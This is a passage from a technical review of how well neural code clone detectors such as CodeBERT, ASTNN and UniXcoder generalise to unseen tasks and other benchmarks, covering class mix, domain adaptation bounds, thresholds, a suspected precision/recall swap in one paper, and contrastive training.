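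Results on contest code can also be much better. *CONCORD* (2023), which proposes a pretraining method, also tests CodeBERT on the collection behind OJClone, with 64 problems for training, 16 for validation and 24 for testing. For each test program, the model ranks the others by similarity. The score, MAP@R, is highest when all 499 other solutions to the same problem come first. CodeBERT scored 82.7%. In a random ordering, only about 4% of the places would hold a solution to the same problem. On CodeNet's Java programs, with 125 training problems and 63 unseen test problems, CodeBERT scored 81.1%.

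These figures measure ranking, which needs no threshold, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 score of 0.42. CodeBERT also had the advantages of general pretraining and more training problems than Liu and colleagues' models started with. Pretraining on code may not have mattered much, because RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ordinary text, still scored 76.7% and 75.5%. At least on contest solutions, a fine-tuned transformer can rank programs for new problems quite well.

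### A precision of 0.98 on BigCloneBench

Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) ran the first such test of CodeBERT on BigCloneBench in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, and found that recall fell sharply but precision rose. They fine-tuned the model on about 90,000 pairs, a tenth of the CodeXGLUE training set, then built two new test sets from the full BigCloneBench. One excluded every pair with a method from CodeXGLUE's training or validation data, and the other excluded the functionalities in those data. CodeXGLUE does not list functionalities, so they had to reconstruct them. They managed this for about 60% of the clone pairs and found 12 functionalities.

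The first three columns of scores are theirs. The last is an estimate, explained below.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE test set | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Methods not used for training | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Functionalities not used for training | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.23 to 0.37 |

In the full BigCloneBench, 96.9% of the labelled pairs are clones, so a detector that guessed at random would have a precision of 0.97. A precision of 0.98 is therefore only slightly better than chance.

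Sonnekalb and colleagues do not give the class mix of the two filtered sets. If p is the share of clones, the false-positive rate follows from precision and recall:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.969, CodeBERT wrongly flagged about 30% of the non-clones in the first new set and 23% in the second as clones, compared with about 1% in the CodeXGLUE test set. The new sets contained too few non-clones for these false alarms to affect precision.

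The second set may have an even higher share of clones. CodeXGLUE's methods come from the first version of BigCloneBench, which had 6.2 million clone pairs. That version must have included Copy File, because all the other functionalities together have only about 4 million. Removing Copy File removes most of the non-clones, leaving a set that is 98.0% clones. If the second set has that share, the estimated false-positive rate is 37%, higher than the recall of 33%, and CodeBERT would have done slightly worse than guessing.

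Heinze points out that CodeBERT lost recall in Sonnekalb and colleagues' tests but mainly precision in his own. The share of clones in the tests probably explains the disagreement. Almost all of Sonnekalb and colleagues' pairs were clones, so precision could hardly fall, while far fewer of Heinze's were. The low recall is a real finding, because recall does not depend on the share of clones. CodeBERT missed two thirds of the labelled clones for tasks outside its training data.

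The result for unseen methods is harder to interpret. If CodeXGLUE splits its data by method, its ordinary test set also consists of unseen methods, and CodeBERT's recall there was 0.96. In that case, the novelty of the methods alone can't explain why recall fell to 0.52 on Sonnekalb and colleagues' first set. That set also includes functionalities that CodeXGLUE lacks, and a different selection of pairs from the functionalities the two share.

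A graph model lost less in another experiment from the same year. In *Experiments on code clone detection and machine learning*, Schäfer, Amme and Heinze tested FA-AST+GMN on functionalities that were absent from its training data. Heinze reports that F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.72, with losses in both precision and recall. The experiment used all of BigCloneBench and a representation of compiled Java code instead of source text. How good 0.72 is also depends on the class mix. The always-clone baseline scores slightly lower than that on a balanced test, but 0.984 on the full set of labelled pairs.

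*Assessing and Improving Dataset and Evaluation Methodology in Deep Learning* (2023) compared several ways of splitting the data and introduced revised versions of BigCloneBench and the Google Code Jam set. In the largest difference, the same model's F1 fell from 0.9 to 0.4. That drop reflects changes in the dataset as well as the split, so it is unclear how much of it comes from unseen functionalities. Some published detectors did only about as well as a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks.

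### A balanced test of 23 functionalities

Kitsios and colleagues built a new selection from BigCloneBench to remove the imbalance between functionalities. The selection used in several earlier papers had 20,000 clone pairs and 20,000 non-clone pairs, but the Copy File functionality made up 60% of it and the three largest functionalities made up 90%. Only 10 of the 43 functionalities had at least ten pairs, so a good score on that selection is weak evidence of how well a model handles the other 33.

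Their balanced version has 4,600 pairs, drawn at random from the 23 functionalities that had enough of both classes. The one-vs-rest test holds out each functionality in turn. They also trained on all 23 functionalities and tested on SemanticCloneBench's Java pairs, and vice versa.

They tested CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid. CodeGrid places a snippet's tokens on a grid that preserves the code's layout, then processes the grid with a convolutional network, much as an image classifier processes a picture. The table gives accuracy, the share of pairs that a model labels correctly, followed by F1. Half the pairs in each test are clones, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50 and the always-clone baseline gets an F1 of 0.667.

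| Model | Random split (F1 only) | One-vs-rest | BigCloneBench → SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench → BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.940 | 0.823 / 0.855 | 0.498 / 0.657 | 0.509 / 0.632 |
| ASTNN | 0.978 | 0.708 / 0.773 | 0.487 / 0.652 | 0.510 / 0.427 |
| CodeGrid | 0.925 | 0.560 / 0.667 | 0.510 / 0.638 | 0.521 / 0.498 |

Kitsios and colleagues changed both the data and the way of dividing it, so the lower scores might have come from the new selection of pairs. As a control, they also divided the same 4,600 pairs at random, and all three models had an F1 of at least 0.925, about as high as in the original papers. The balanced selection is therefore not too hard or too small for these models as long as the tasks are familiar.

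The control is less informative about why the models did so well. If Kitsios and colleagues split the pairs rather than the methods between training and testing, as their description suggests, a model could label many test pairs correctly by recognizing exemplars it saw in training. All 2,300 non-clone pairs contain an exemplar, and the 23 functionalities have at most 81 exemplars in total, so each exemplar appears in at least 28 non-clone pairs on average. Nobody has checked whether the models rely on this. If they do, part of the difference between the control and the one-vs-rest test arises because the one-vs-rest test removes these familiar methods.

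In the one-vs-rest test, F1 fell below the control by 8.5 points for CodeBERT, about 20 for ASTNN and 26 for CodeGrid. CodeBERT still labelled 82% of the pairs correctly. CodeGrid had the highest published F1 of the three on familiar tasks, 0.978 in its original paper, but in this test its F1 matched that of a detector that labels every pair a clone.

These are averages over 23 tests, and performance varied between functionalities. With a different training objective (contrastive training), CodeBERT had an accuracy of 95% on shuffling an array, while CodeGrid had 52%. But CodeGrid reached 94% on secure hashing, and only ASTNN came close to perfect on opening a web page in the system's browser, with 96%. A study that holds out only one or two functionalities could therefore rank the models in almost any order.

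### A likely misprint in the cross-benchmark results

In both cross-benchmark tests, all three models had accuracies between 0.487 and 0.521, so none could distinguish clones from non-clones. Their F1 scores still range from 0.43 to 0.66, depending mainly on how often each model predicted "clone".

The precision and recall printed for CodeBERT on SemanticCloneBench do not fit the printed accuracy of 49.8%, as the next table shows. For this test, with 1,000 clones and 1,000 non-clones, the paper lists a precision of 0.961 and a recall of 0.499. Those values would mean that CodeBERT is usually right when it labels a pair as a clone but misses half the clones.

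| | As printed | With precision and recall exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.961 | 0.499 |
| Recall | 0.499 | 0.961 |
| Clones found, of 1,000 | 499 | 961 |
| Non-clones flagged, of 1,000 | 20 | 965 |
| Accuracy | 73.9% | 49.8% |

Swapping precision and recall leaves F1 at 0.657, so the mistake can't be detected from F1. The swap also resolves the mismatch in the reverse test, where the printed precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 71%. The swapped values imply about 51%, close to the printed 50.9%.

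Precision and recall also appear to be swapped in another table from Kitsios and colleagues, who repeated the experiments with OJClone in place of BigCloneBench. For CodeBERT on SemanticCloneBench's C pairs, the table lists a precision of 0.168 and a recall of 0.820. On a balanced set of 2,000 pairs, those values would require about 4,060 false positives, but there are only 1,000 non-clones. Swapping them gives an accuracy of 56.6%, which matches the printed figure.

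It is therefore very likely that the paper swapped CodeBERT's precision and recall in these tests, and that CodeBERT, trained on BigCloneBench, labelled about 96% of all the SemanticCloneBench pairs as clones. ASTNN did the same, and its printed values are consistent. CodeGrid's recall of 0.355 in the reverse test appears to be a separate misprint, since its F1 and accuracy both imply about 0.475.

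With this correction, the studies of CodeBERT on this benchmark agree better. Heinze copied the printed values into his comparison of four of these studies, where they appeared to be the opposite of his own result. Once the values are swapped, three of the four (Arshad and colleagues, Kitsios and colleagues, and Heinze) show high recall and a precision of about one half. Only Pinku and colleagues found a model that missed more than half of the clones.

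Kitsios and colleagues report that F1 fell by up to 48%, and by 31% on average. Both figures are percentage points, and the average includes the one-vs-rest tests. The largest fall in their table, however, is 51 points, for ASTNN, whose F1 fell from a published 0.938 to 0.427.

### New tasks compared with a new benchmark

CodeBERT handled new tasks within BigCloneBench much better than a new benchmark. Its accuracy was 32 points above guessing in the one-vs-rest test and no better than guessing on SemanticCloneBench. It trained on 4,400 pairs for the first test and 4,600 for the second, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. ASTNN also did better on new tasks than on a new benchmark, but by a smaller margin. CodeGrid's accuracy was already close to guessing on new tasks, so it had little room to fall further on a new benchmark.

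Unseen functionality seems to be only part of why CodeBERT and ASTNN perform poorly on other benchmarks. Moving from the training benchmark to SemanticCloneBench also changes the code's origin, the definition of a clone and the kind of non-clones. Kitsios and colleagues argue that coding style and application domain should not matter much, since both benchmarks draw on many authors and topics. This is not very convincing, because two collections can each be varied and still differ from each other, as methods from complete projects and snippets written to answer a question probably do.

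The comparison can't show how much each change contributes, partly because some unseen tasks resemble the training tasks more than others. BigCloneBench's functionalities overlap, so a model tested on one file operation may have trained on another. Stack Overflow questions cover a much wider range of tasks, so some of the loss between the two tests may still be due to new functionality that is less similar to the training tasks.

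Patterns that recur across all of the benchmark's functionalities may also raise the one-vs-rest score. For example, many of the single-purpose exemplars are probably short and tidy, so a detector could learn that pairs containing one such method tend to be non-clones. That rule would work even on a task the detector has never seen, but it would be useless on SemanticCloneBench, where the non-clones are answers to unrelated questions.

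The small training set and the training of only CodeBERT's last layer are not the main explanation. Heinze trained CodeBERT on the much larger CodeXGLUE subset, and the model's precision and recall on SemanticCloneBench still imply an accuracy of about 55%.

Training on a wider range of tasks was not enough either. SemanticCloneBench's 1,000 Java clone pairs each come from a different question, yet models trained on them were only 51% to 52% accurate on BigCloneBench. Liu and colleagues found that more varied training data helped, but they tested on problems from the same collection. A model trained on SemanticCloneBench can separate clones from non-clones by topic alone, but topic is a poor way to identify BigCloneBench's original non-clones. This explanation fits the results for CodeBERT, which (with the columns exchanged) labelled about 84% of the BigCloneBench pairs as clones, but not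 those for ASTNN, which labelled only about a third as clones.

The choice of training benchmark makes some difference. ASTNN was 66.4% accurate on SemanticCloneBench's C pairs after training on OJClone, and 48.7% accurate on the Java pairs after training on BigCloneBench. CodeBERT reached 56.6%, while CodeGrid labelled every pair a clone. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different programming languages, but OJClone's definition of a clone is closer than BigCloneBench's to SemanticCloneBench's. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul raise a related doubt about the one-vs-rest result, because a detector tested on BigCloneBench can also lose points for giving the right answer where the label is wrong.

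## How much of the fall in score can be blamed on the model?

A detector's F1 can fall on a new benchmark for four reasons, and the score alone doesn't tell us which of them applies:

- Different code. The new pairs involve tasks, libraries or styles that the training pairs did not cover, and the model makes more mistakes on them.
- A different class mix. The model is as good as before at recognising clones and at rejecting non-clones, but the test contains more or fewer clones.
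- A different meaning of "clone". The model's answers are correct by the rule of its training benchmark, and the new benchmark follows another rule.
- A badly placed threshold. The model gives most clones higher scores than most non-clones, but the cut-off from the old benchmark falls in the wrong place for the new one.

Mistakes on code unlike the training data are the model's failure, since a clone detector is meant to work on code that nobody has labelled. A badly placed threshold is a failure of the detector as delivered, but users with some labelled pairs can correct it without retraining. The proportion of clones in the benchmark and its definition of a clone are properties of the test, so the model isn't to blame for a fall in score that they cause.

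### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier that trains on one dataset (the source, S) and then faces another (the target, T). Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error rate ε(h) is the share of pairs that the model h labels wrongly. The source error ε_S(h) is small for all the neural detectors. For Heinze's CodeBERT, precision and recall imply an error of 1.7% on the CodeXGLUE test and 44.5% on SemanticCloneBench, so the other two terms must add up to at least 0.43.

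The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently models can behave on the two datasets:

d(S, T) = 2 · max |Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′]|

The maximum is over all pairs of models h and h′ of the same kind. Suppose two versions of CodeBERT disagree on 1% of BigCloneBench pairs but on 50% of SemanticCloneBench pairs. Half the divergence is then at least 0.49. Training on BigCloneBench provides almost no basis for choosing between the two versions, but on each SemanticCloneBench pair where they disagree, one of them is wrong.

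Since the divergence does not depend on labels, researchers can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell which dataset an input came from. If the datasets are easy to tell apart, the divergence is large and the bound is loose, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A classifier that misclassified only 5% of each dataset would give an estimate of about 0.90 for half the divergence, and the bound would then allow almost any target error. Stack Overflow answers and methods from complete projects are probably about that easy to tell apart.

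The last term, λ, is the joint error, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that kind can reach. Conflicting labels make it large. Suppose the same pairs, such as a file copy paired with an FTP upload, make up a fifth of each dataset, and the source labels them clones while the target labels them non-clones. Any model is wrong about each of these pairs in one of the two datasets, so its source and target errors add up to at least 0.20.

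*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that a large joint error removes any guarantee of good performance on the target. In fact, the definition of joint error implies that when it is large, a model with a low source error must perform badly on the target. In the example, a model with a source error of 0.02 must have a target error of at least 0.18, whatever its architecture.

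Roy and colleagues trained one UniXcoder model on both BigCloneBench and CLCDSA, a set of Java and Python contest solutions, and got F1 scores of 0.933 and 0.922. The corresponding precision and recall imply error rates of about 0.018 and 0.076, so the joint error, which can't exceed their sum, is at most about 0.09. UniXcoder trained on BigCloneBench alone mislabels about 48% of the CLCDSA pairs. The joint error can explain little of that, and for the bound to hold, half the divergence must be at least 0.37. However, the low joint error doesn't show that the two benchmarks agree on what a clone is, because conflicting labels raise it only if a model can't tell which dataset a pair belongs to. Every CLCDSA pair includes a Python program and no BigCloneBench pair does, so a single model can learn a separate rule for each.

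The bound is an upper limit, so large terms do not predict a large fall. If two collections differ only in how programmers name their variables, a classifier could separate them perfectly, which makes the divergence large, but a detector that ignored names would do equally well on both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says that the joint error is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. The paper replaces the joint error with a direct measure of how much the two labelling rules differ, which is closer to the question about clone definitions.

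The sampling term makes the published version even less informative for large networks, because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. If CodeBERT's VC dimension were only a tenth of its parameter count of 125 million, the term would exceed 100 for a sample the size of the CodeXGLUE test set, although no error rate can exceed 1.

The three terms do not match the four causes one to one. The divergence covers both unfamiliar code and a changed class mix, while a badly placed threshold has no separate term because the threshold is part of h. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses "domain adaptation" for cases where the inputs change but the task stays the same. Moving from BigCloneBench to another clone benchmark usually changes both the inputs and the task. Even when the task stays the same, the results in the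 survey show that neither a small divergence nor a small joint error is enough by itself for adaptation to succeed.

Some failures would happen to any model that learned only from the source benchmark. If the target benchmark contains inputs that the source never covers, two versions of the target could give those inputs opposite labels without any change to the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that no such model can guarantee a low error on both versions. Similarly, BigCloneBench's labels do not determine the right answer for tasks outside its 43 functionalities. A detector can get those pairs right only if its pretraining or architecture favours the right answer.

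### What the class mix does to precision

The effect of the class mix, unlike the divergence, is easy to calculate. Suppose a test has N pairs and a share p of them are clones. A model with recall r flags prN clones. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags (1 − p)fN non-clones. Precision is the number of flagged clones divided by the number of flagged pairs, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

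Recall and the false-positive rate each depend on only one class. Adding more clones of the same kind to a test changes neither, but it raises precision and therefore F1.

Heinze's tables give precision and recall, and the formula turns these into false-positive rates. Each cell below lists recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Model | BigCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench | SeSaMe | FEMPD | ProjectCodeNet |
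|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.72 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.34 |
| UniXcoder | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| CodeT5 | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.73 / 0.57 |
| FA-AST+GMN | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.06 |

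A model that guesses at random has equal recall and false-positive rate, so recall minus false-positive rate roughly measures how well a model separates the classes. On BigCloneBench, the difference is at least 0.93 for every model. The largest difference on any other benchmark is 0.50, for UniXcoder on SeSaMe.

CodeBERT's false-positive rate rises from about 1.3% on the CodeXGLUE test to about 63% on SemanticCloneBench. The fall in precision, from 0.92 to 0.54, greatly understates this change because the share of pairs that are clones also rises, from 13.7% to 50%. If CodeBERT had kept its CodeXGLUE recall and false-positive rate, the balanced mix would have raised its F1 from 0.94 to 0.97. With its SemanticCloneBench error rates and CodeXGLUE's class mix, its F1 would be only 0.26, instead of the 0.62 in the paper.

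The same calculation for the other test sets shows that the class mix caused almost none of CodeBERT's fall. If its error rates had not changed, its F1 would have been between 0.93 (on SeSaMe) and 0.98 (on FEMPD).

Differences in the share of clones badly distort comparisons between the test sets. CodeBERT got its lowest transfer F1 on SeSaMe (0.26) and its highest on FEMPD (0.76), but it separated clones from non-clones better on SeSaMe. Its recall was about the same on both, and it mislabelled 64% of non-clones as clones on SeSaMe, compared with 94% on FEMPD. If SeSaMe had FEMPD's share of clones, CodeBERT's F1 there would be about 0.80.

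In a search through a real project, a far smaller share of the pairs are clones than in any of these tests, because each method is compared with many unrelated ones. UniXcoder's precision on SemanticCloneBench is 0.78. If it searched 100,000 pairs, of which 1% were clones, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would find 530 of the 1,000 clones and flag about 14,800 of the 99,000 non-clones. Its precision would then be 530 / 15,330, or about 0.03, and a programmer would have to check about 28 false alarms for every clone found.

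The formula assumes that the non-clones in the search are about as difficult as those in the test. This is reasonable here, since most non-clones in SemanticCloneBench are pairs of unrelated code, like those in a search.

This loss of precision can occur even if the model generalises. If 1% of the pairs were clones, UniXcoder's precision would be only 0.46 with the same recall and false-positive rate it had on BigCloneBench.

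### Scores against the always-clone baseline

The baseline F1 of 2p / (1 + p) depends on the class mix. The next table compares it with the best neural model's F1 on each of Heinze's test sets.

| Test set | Share of clones | Always-clone F1 | Best neural F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench (CodeXGLUE test) | 13.7% | 0.24 | 0.95 (GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) |
| SemanticCloneBench | 50% | 0.667 | 0.63 (UniXcoder) |
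| ProjectCodeNet | 50% | 0.667 | 0.64 (CodeBERT) |
| FEMPD | 61.2% | 0.76 | 0.76 (CodeBERT) |
| SeSaMe | 10.8% | 0.19 | 0.57 (FA-AST+GMN) |

On SemanticCloneBench, ProjectCodeNet and FEMPD, no neural model clearly beats the baseline of giving every pair the same answer. On SeSaMe, every model except CodeT5 clearly beats it, and UniXcoder and FA-AST+GMN score about three times as high as the baseline. An average F1 over the four sets therefore combines results that are good given the proportion of clones in the set with results that are not clearly better than the baseline.

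A model with a lower F1 than the baseline can still be more useful. On SemanticCloneBench, UniXcoder correctly labels 530 of the 1,000 clones and about 850 of the 1,000 non-clones. Its accuracy is 69%, compared with 50% for the baseline, and its MCC is about 0.40, compared with 0. Its F1 is lower because F1 does not count correctly labeled non-clones.

Ranking models by F1 can also put them in the wrong order. On SemanticCloneBench, CodeBERT has an F1 of 0.62 and CodeT5 has 0.41, but CodeT5 labels more of the pairs correctly (about 60%, compared with about 55% for CodeBERT).

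Any detector with an adjustable threshold can match the baseline's F1, since a low enough threshold labels every pair a clone. If a detector's F1 is below the baseline, some other threshold would have given a higher F1, though not necessarily a better detector. On a ROC plot, the always-clone baseline is in the top right corner, where the false-positive rate and recall are both 1. On SemanticCloneBench, UniXcoder has a false-positive rate of 0.15 and a recall of 0.53, which puts it well above the diagonal of random guessing, so its scores do help distinguish clones from other pairs. On ProjectCodeNet, the rates are 0.75 and 0.78, almost on the diagonal. UniXcoder is therefore close to guessing at that threshold, though one point does not determine the whole curve.

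### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Marchezan and colleagues mention that researchers can set the threshold at a percentile of the similarity scores instead of tuning it on labelled pairs. This requires no labels, but it works well only if the share of pairs above the threshold roughly matches the share that are clones, which the user of a detector seldom knows.

To test whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on others, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul computed similarities with an embedding model that had not trained on BigCloneBench. They found the best threshold for BigCloneBench and applied it to other datasets. On GCJ2-4, a set of Google Code Jam solutions, that threshold gave an MCC of 0.31, while the best threshold for GCJ2-4 gave 0.94.

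The model, the code, the labels and the class mix were the same in both measurements, so the threshold alone accounts for the difference of 0.63. But on three other datasets, the BigCloneBench threshold gave an MCC above 0.9. BigCloneBench is also an unusually bad dataset for tuning this model, because its labelled clones and non-clones have such similar scores. The experiment shows that a misplaced threshold can cause a very large fall in score, but it doesn't show how often this happens to detectors trained on BigCloneBench.

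Within one kind of software, a single threshold can work well. *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) compares three pairs of related static analysers, which are programs that check code without running it. Using one threshold for all three pairs lowered F1 by between 0.005 and 0.013 compared with using the best threshold for each pair, and F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. The test was fairly easy, though, because the researchers chose the common threshold after seeing the results for all three pairs.

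Nobody knows whether the threshold caused some of the worst transfer results. Roy and colleagues labelled a pair a clone when the model gave that label the higher probability, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Their CodeBERT model trained on CLCDSA found none of BigCloneBench's clones. It would also have found none if it had scored every clone 0.04 and every non-clone 0.03, even though those scores rank every clone above every non-clone. The scores from their UniXcoder model trained on CLCDSA averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.245, so many pairs were probably close to the threshold.

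On FEMPD, changing the threshold hardly helps. Higo (2024) confirms in *Dataset of Functionally Equivalent Java Methods* that FEMPD's non-clones passed the generated tests, just as its clones did. Three master's students read 2,194 pairs that had passed and judged 852 of them not to be equivalent. In one of these 852 pairs, both methods check whether two 2D arrays are equal, but one returns false for an empty array and the other returns true. None of the 17 generated tests caught this difference.

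Higo tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 for two neural detectors. InferCode, a network pretrained on syntax trees without clone labels, reached an accuracy of 64.0% at its best threshold, and ASTNN reached 61.3%. Labelling every pair a clone gives 61.2%. ASTNN had even received some further training on FEMPD, but Higo mentions only equivalent pairs when describing it. If the training left out the other pairs, it would have taught ASTNN to label every pair a clone.

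Further training can help a model tell these pairs apart. In *Improving Accuracy of LLM-based Code Clone Detection Using Functionally Equivalent Methods*, Inoue and Higo trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 further on 1,755 FEMPD pairs of both kinds. Its accuracy on 219 other pairs rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Precision rose from 0.69 to 0.84 while recall barely changed, so the model had mainly learned to reject pairs that are almost equivalent. Detectors therefore seem to do worse on FEMPD partly because they weren't trained on labels that follow its strict rule.

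### Dividing the fall between the causes

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates the effect of a change in inputs from the effect of a change in labels. For clone detection, it requires the source error, the target error, and the model's error on the target's pairs when they are labeled by the source's definition of a clone. The difference between the source error and this third error comes from the different pairs, including any change in the class mix. The difference between the third error and the target error comes from the different definition.

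To apply this to BigCloneBench and SemanticCloneBench, someone would have to relabel SemanticCloneBench's pairs by BigCloneBench's rule. The existing labels aren't enough because, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains, two datasets' labels are comparable only on inputs that both contain, and the two benchmarks probably share hardly any pairs.

FEMPD's pairs don't need relabelling for a rough calculation, because BigCloneBench's rule would presumably label nearly all of them as clones. The table assumes that it would label all of them as clones.

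| Model | Error on the CodeXGLUE test | Error on FEMPD if every pair is a clone | Error on FEMPD with its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| UniXcoder | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| CodeT5 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

For CodeBERT, over 90% of the increase in error comes from the change in how a clone is defined. For UniXcoder, nearly all of it comes from the different code pairs. CodeT5 scores better under FEMPD's own labels than under the looser rule because it rejects most pairs, and FEMPD's labels count more of those rejections as correct. A lower score on the same benchmark can therefore reflect a difference in definitions for one model and a failure to recognise unfamiliar code for another.

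CodeBERT's error of 0.04 is still weak evidence that it recognised what the methods have in common. A detector that always answers "clone" would have an error of 0 in that column, and CodeBERT also labelled 63% of the non-clones in SemanticCloneBench as clones.

On SemanticCloneBench and ProjectCodeNet, the difference in how clones are defined can explain few of the false alarms, since few of the non-clones there would be clones even by BigCloneBench's rule. The class mix would have raised F1 slightly on both. That leaves unfamiliar code and badly placed thresholds as the main causes. Heinze's tables give F1 at only one threshold, so they can't be used to separate the two effects, but his ROC curves contain the necessary information. Comparing each model's F1 at its original threshold with its F1 at the best threshold for each benchmark would show how much of the fall a user could recover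 without retraining the model.

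## Which training methods narrow the gap?

Contrastive training gives the clearest zero-shot gain, raising CodeBERT's F1 on SemanticCloneBench from 0.66 to 0.84. Other methods have larger reported gains, but they use pairs from the target benchmark, with or without labels, so their results are not zero-shot.

### Contrastive training

An ordinary clone classifier learns only to output the right label for each pair. Contrastive training works on the distance between the two snippets' vectors. Kitsios and colleagues borrowed the idea from tasks such as face verification, where a network has to compare the faces of people who were absent from its training data. They replaced the final classifiers of CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid with a version that embeds each snippet separately and minimises

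L = (1 / 2N) Σ [ yᵢ dᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)² ]

Here N is the number of pairs, dᵢ is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of pair i, and yᵢ is 1 for a clone and 0 for a non-clone. The constant m is the margin.

The first term applies only to clone pairs, and training pulls their vectors together. The second applies only to non-clone pairs, and training pushes their vectors apart until the distance between them reaches the margin. With the margin of 0.5 that Kitsios and colleagues chose, a clone pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.16 to the sum, and a non-clone pair at the same distance adds 0.01. A non-clone pair at distance 0.5 or more adds nothing.

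The trained model classifies a pair as a clone if the cosine of its vectors is at least 0.5. This rule does not quite match the loss. Two vectors of length 1 at a distance of 0.5 have a cosine of 0.875, so a non-clone pair can satisfy the loss and still be classified as a clone. How often this happens depends on the lengths of the vectors.

Training used no pairs from the target benchmark. Kitsios and colleagues chose the margin and a normalisation step by trying six combinations, but don't say which data they tested these on. If they used target pairs, the results are not quite zero-shot.

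Each cell below gives accuracy and F1 before the arrow for the ordinary model, and after it for the contrastive one.

| Test | CodeBERT | ASTNN | CodeGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench → SemanticCloneBench (Java) | 0.50 / 0.66 → 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.49 / 0.65 → 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.64 → 0.51 / 0.64 |
| SemanticCloneBench → BigCloneBench | 0.51 / 0.63 → 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.43 → 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.50 → 0.64 / 0.67 |
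| One-vs-rest within BigCloneBench | 0.82 / 0.86 → 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.77 → 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.67 → 0.70 / 0.76 |
| OJClone → SemanticCloneBench (C) | 0.57 / 0.28 → 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.60 → 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.67 → 0.54 / 0.58 |
| SemanticCloneBench → OJClone | 0.88 / 0.18 → 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.76 / 0.23 → 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.58 / 0.15 → 0.69 / 0.15 |

Contrastive training improves CodeBERT's results on SemanticCloneBench's Java pairs by making it better at rejecting non-clones. The paper seems to have swapped precision and recall for the contrastive CodeBERT too. If we swap them back, the contrastive model found 89% of the clones and wrongly flagged about 21% of the non-clones, while the ordinary model wrongly flagged about 97% of the non-clones.

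The improvement may not come from the contrastive loss. The ordinary CodeBERT reads both snippets as one sequence, while the contrastive version embeds them separately and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. That change alone might have helped, since Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that an embedding model with no training on BigCloneBench separated clones from non-clones almost perfectly on six other datasets. Testing CodeBERT with the cosine comparison but no contrastive training would settle this, but Kitsios and colleagues report no such test.

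After training on SemanticCloneBench, ASTNN's F1 on BigCloneBench rose by 26 points, but its accuracy rose by only 7. Most of the F1 gain came from labeling more pairs as clones, which raised recall from 0.37 to 0.90. The new F1 of 0.68 is barely above the 0.667 that a model would get by labeling every pair a clone.

Contrastive training produced a statistically significant improvement only for CodeGrid on new tasks within BigCloneBench. ASTNN's average F1 fell by almost 4 points, and Kitsios and colleagues looked for the reason in three of the 23 functionalities. For Copy File, the contrastive ASTNN misclassified 40 pairs that the ordinary one had classified correctly, and 37 of these were pairs that the benchmark labels as clones. Kitsios and colleagues read the 37 pairs and judged that 33 were not clones if the two methods must share a main purpose. In one pair, the first method copies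 a file, while the second also imports a certificate into a Java key store. They conclude that ASTNN had learned a stricter definition of a clone, which lowered its score.

The count of 33 is weak evidence for this explanation. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's sample had 211 Copy File clone pairs, of which 201 failed the same criterion, so a detector that rejected Copy File clones at random would be "correct" about as often, or slightly more often. The other two functionalities, greatest common divisor and palindrome tests, support the explanation better. All of their labelled clones met the strict criterion, and the contrastive ASTNN did better on them than the ordinary one.

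Contrastive training requires little beyond ordinary training. Both need labelled clones and non-clones from the source benchmark. Contrastive training also produces one reusable vector per snippet, so large searches take less computation.

### More varied training data and unknown words

Other changes to training also require no target data. As described earlier, ASTNN and TBCCD both did better on unseen OJClone problems after training on a wider range of problems. *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities* kept the number of training pairs fixed, so the extra work is in finding more tasks. That is easy with contest problems, which each have many solutions, but much harder with production code.

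TBCCD also copes better with new problems because it builds each name's vector from its characters. Earlier characters get more weight:

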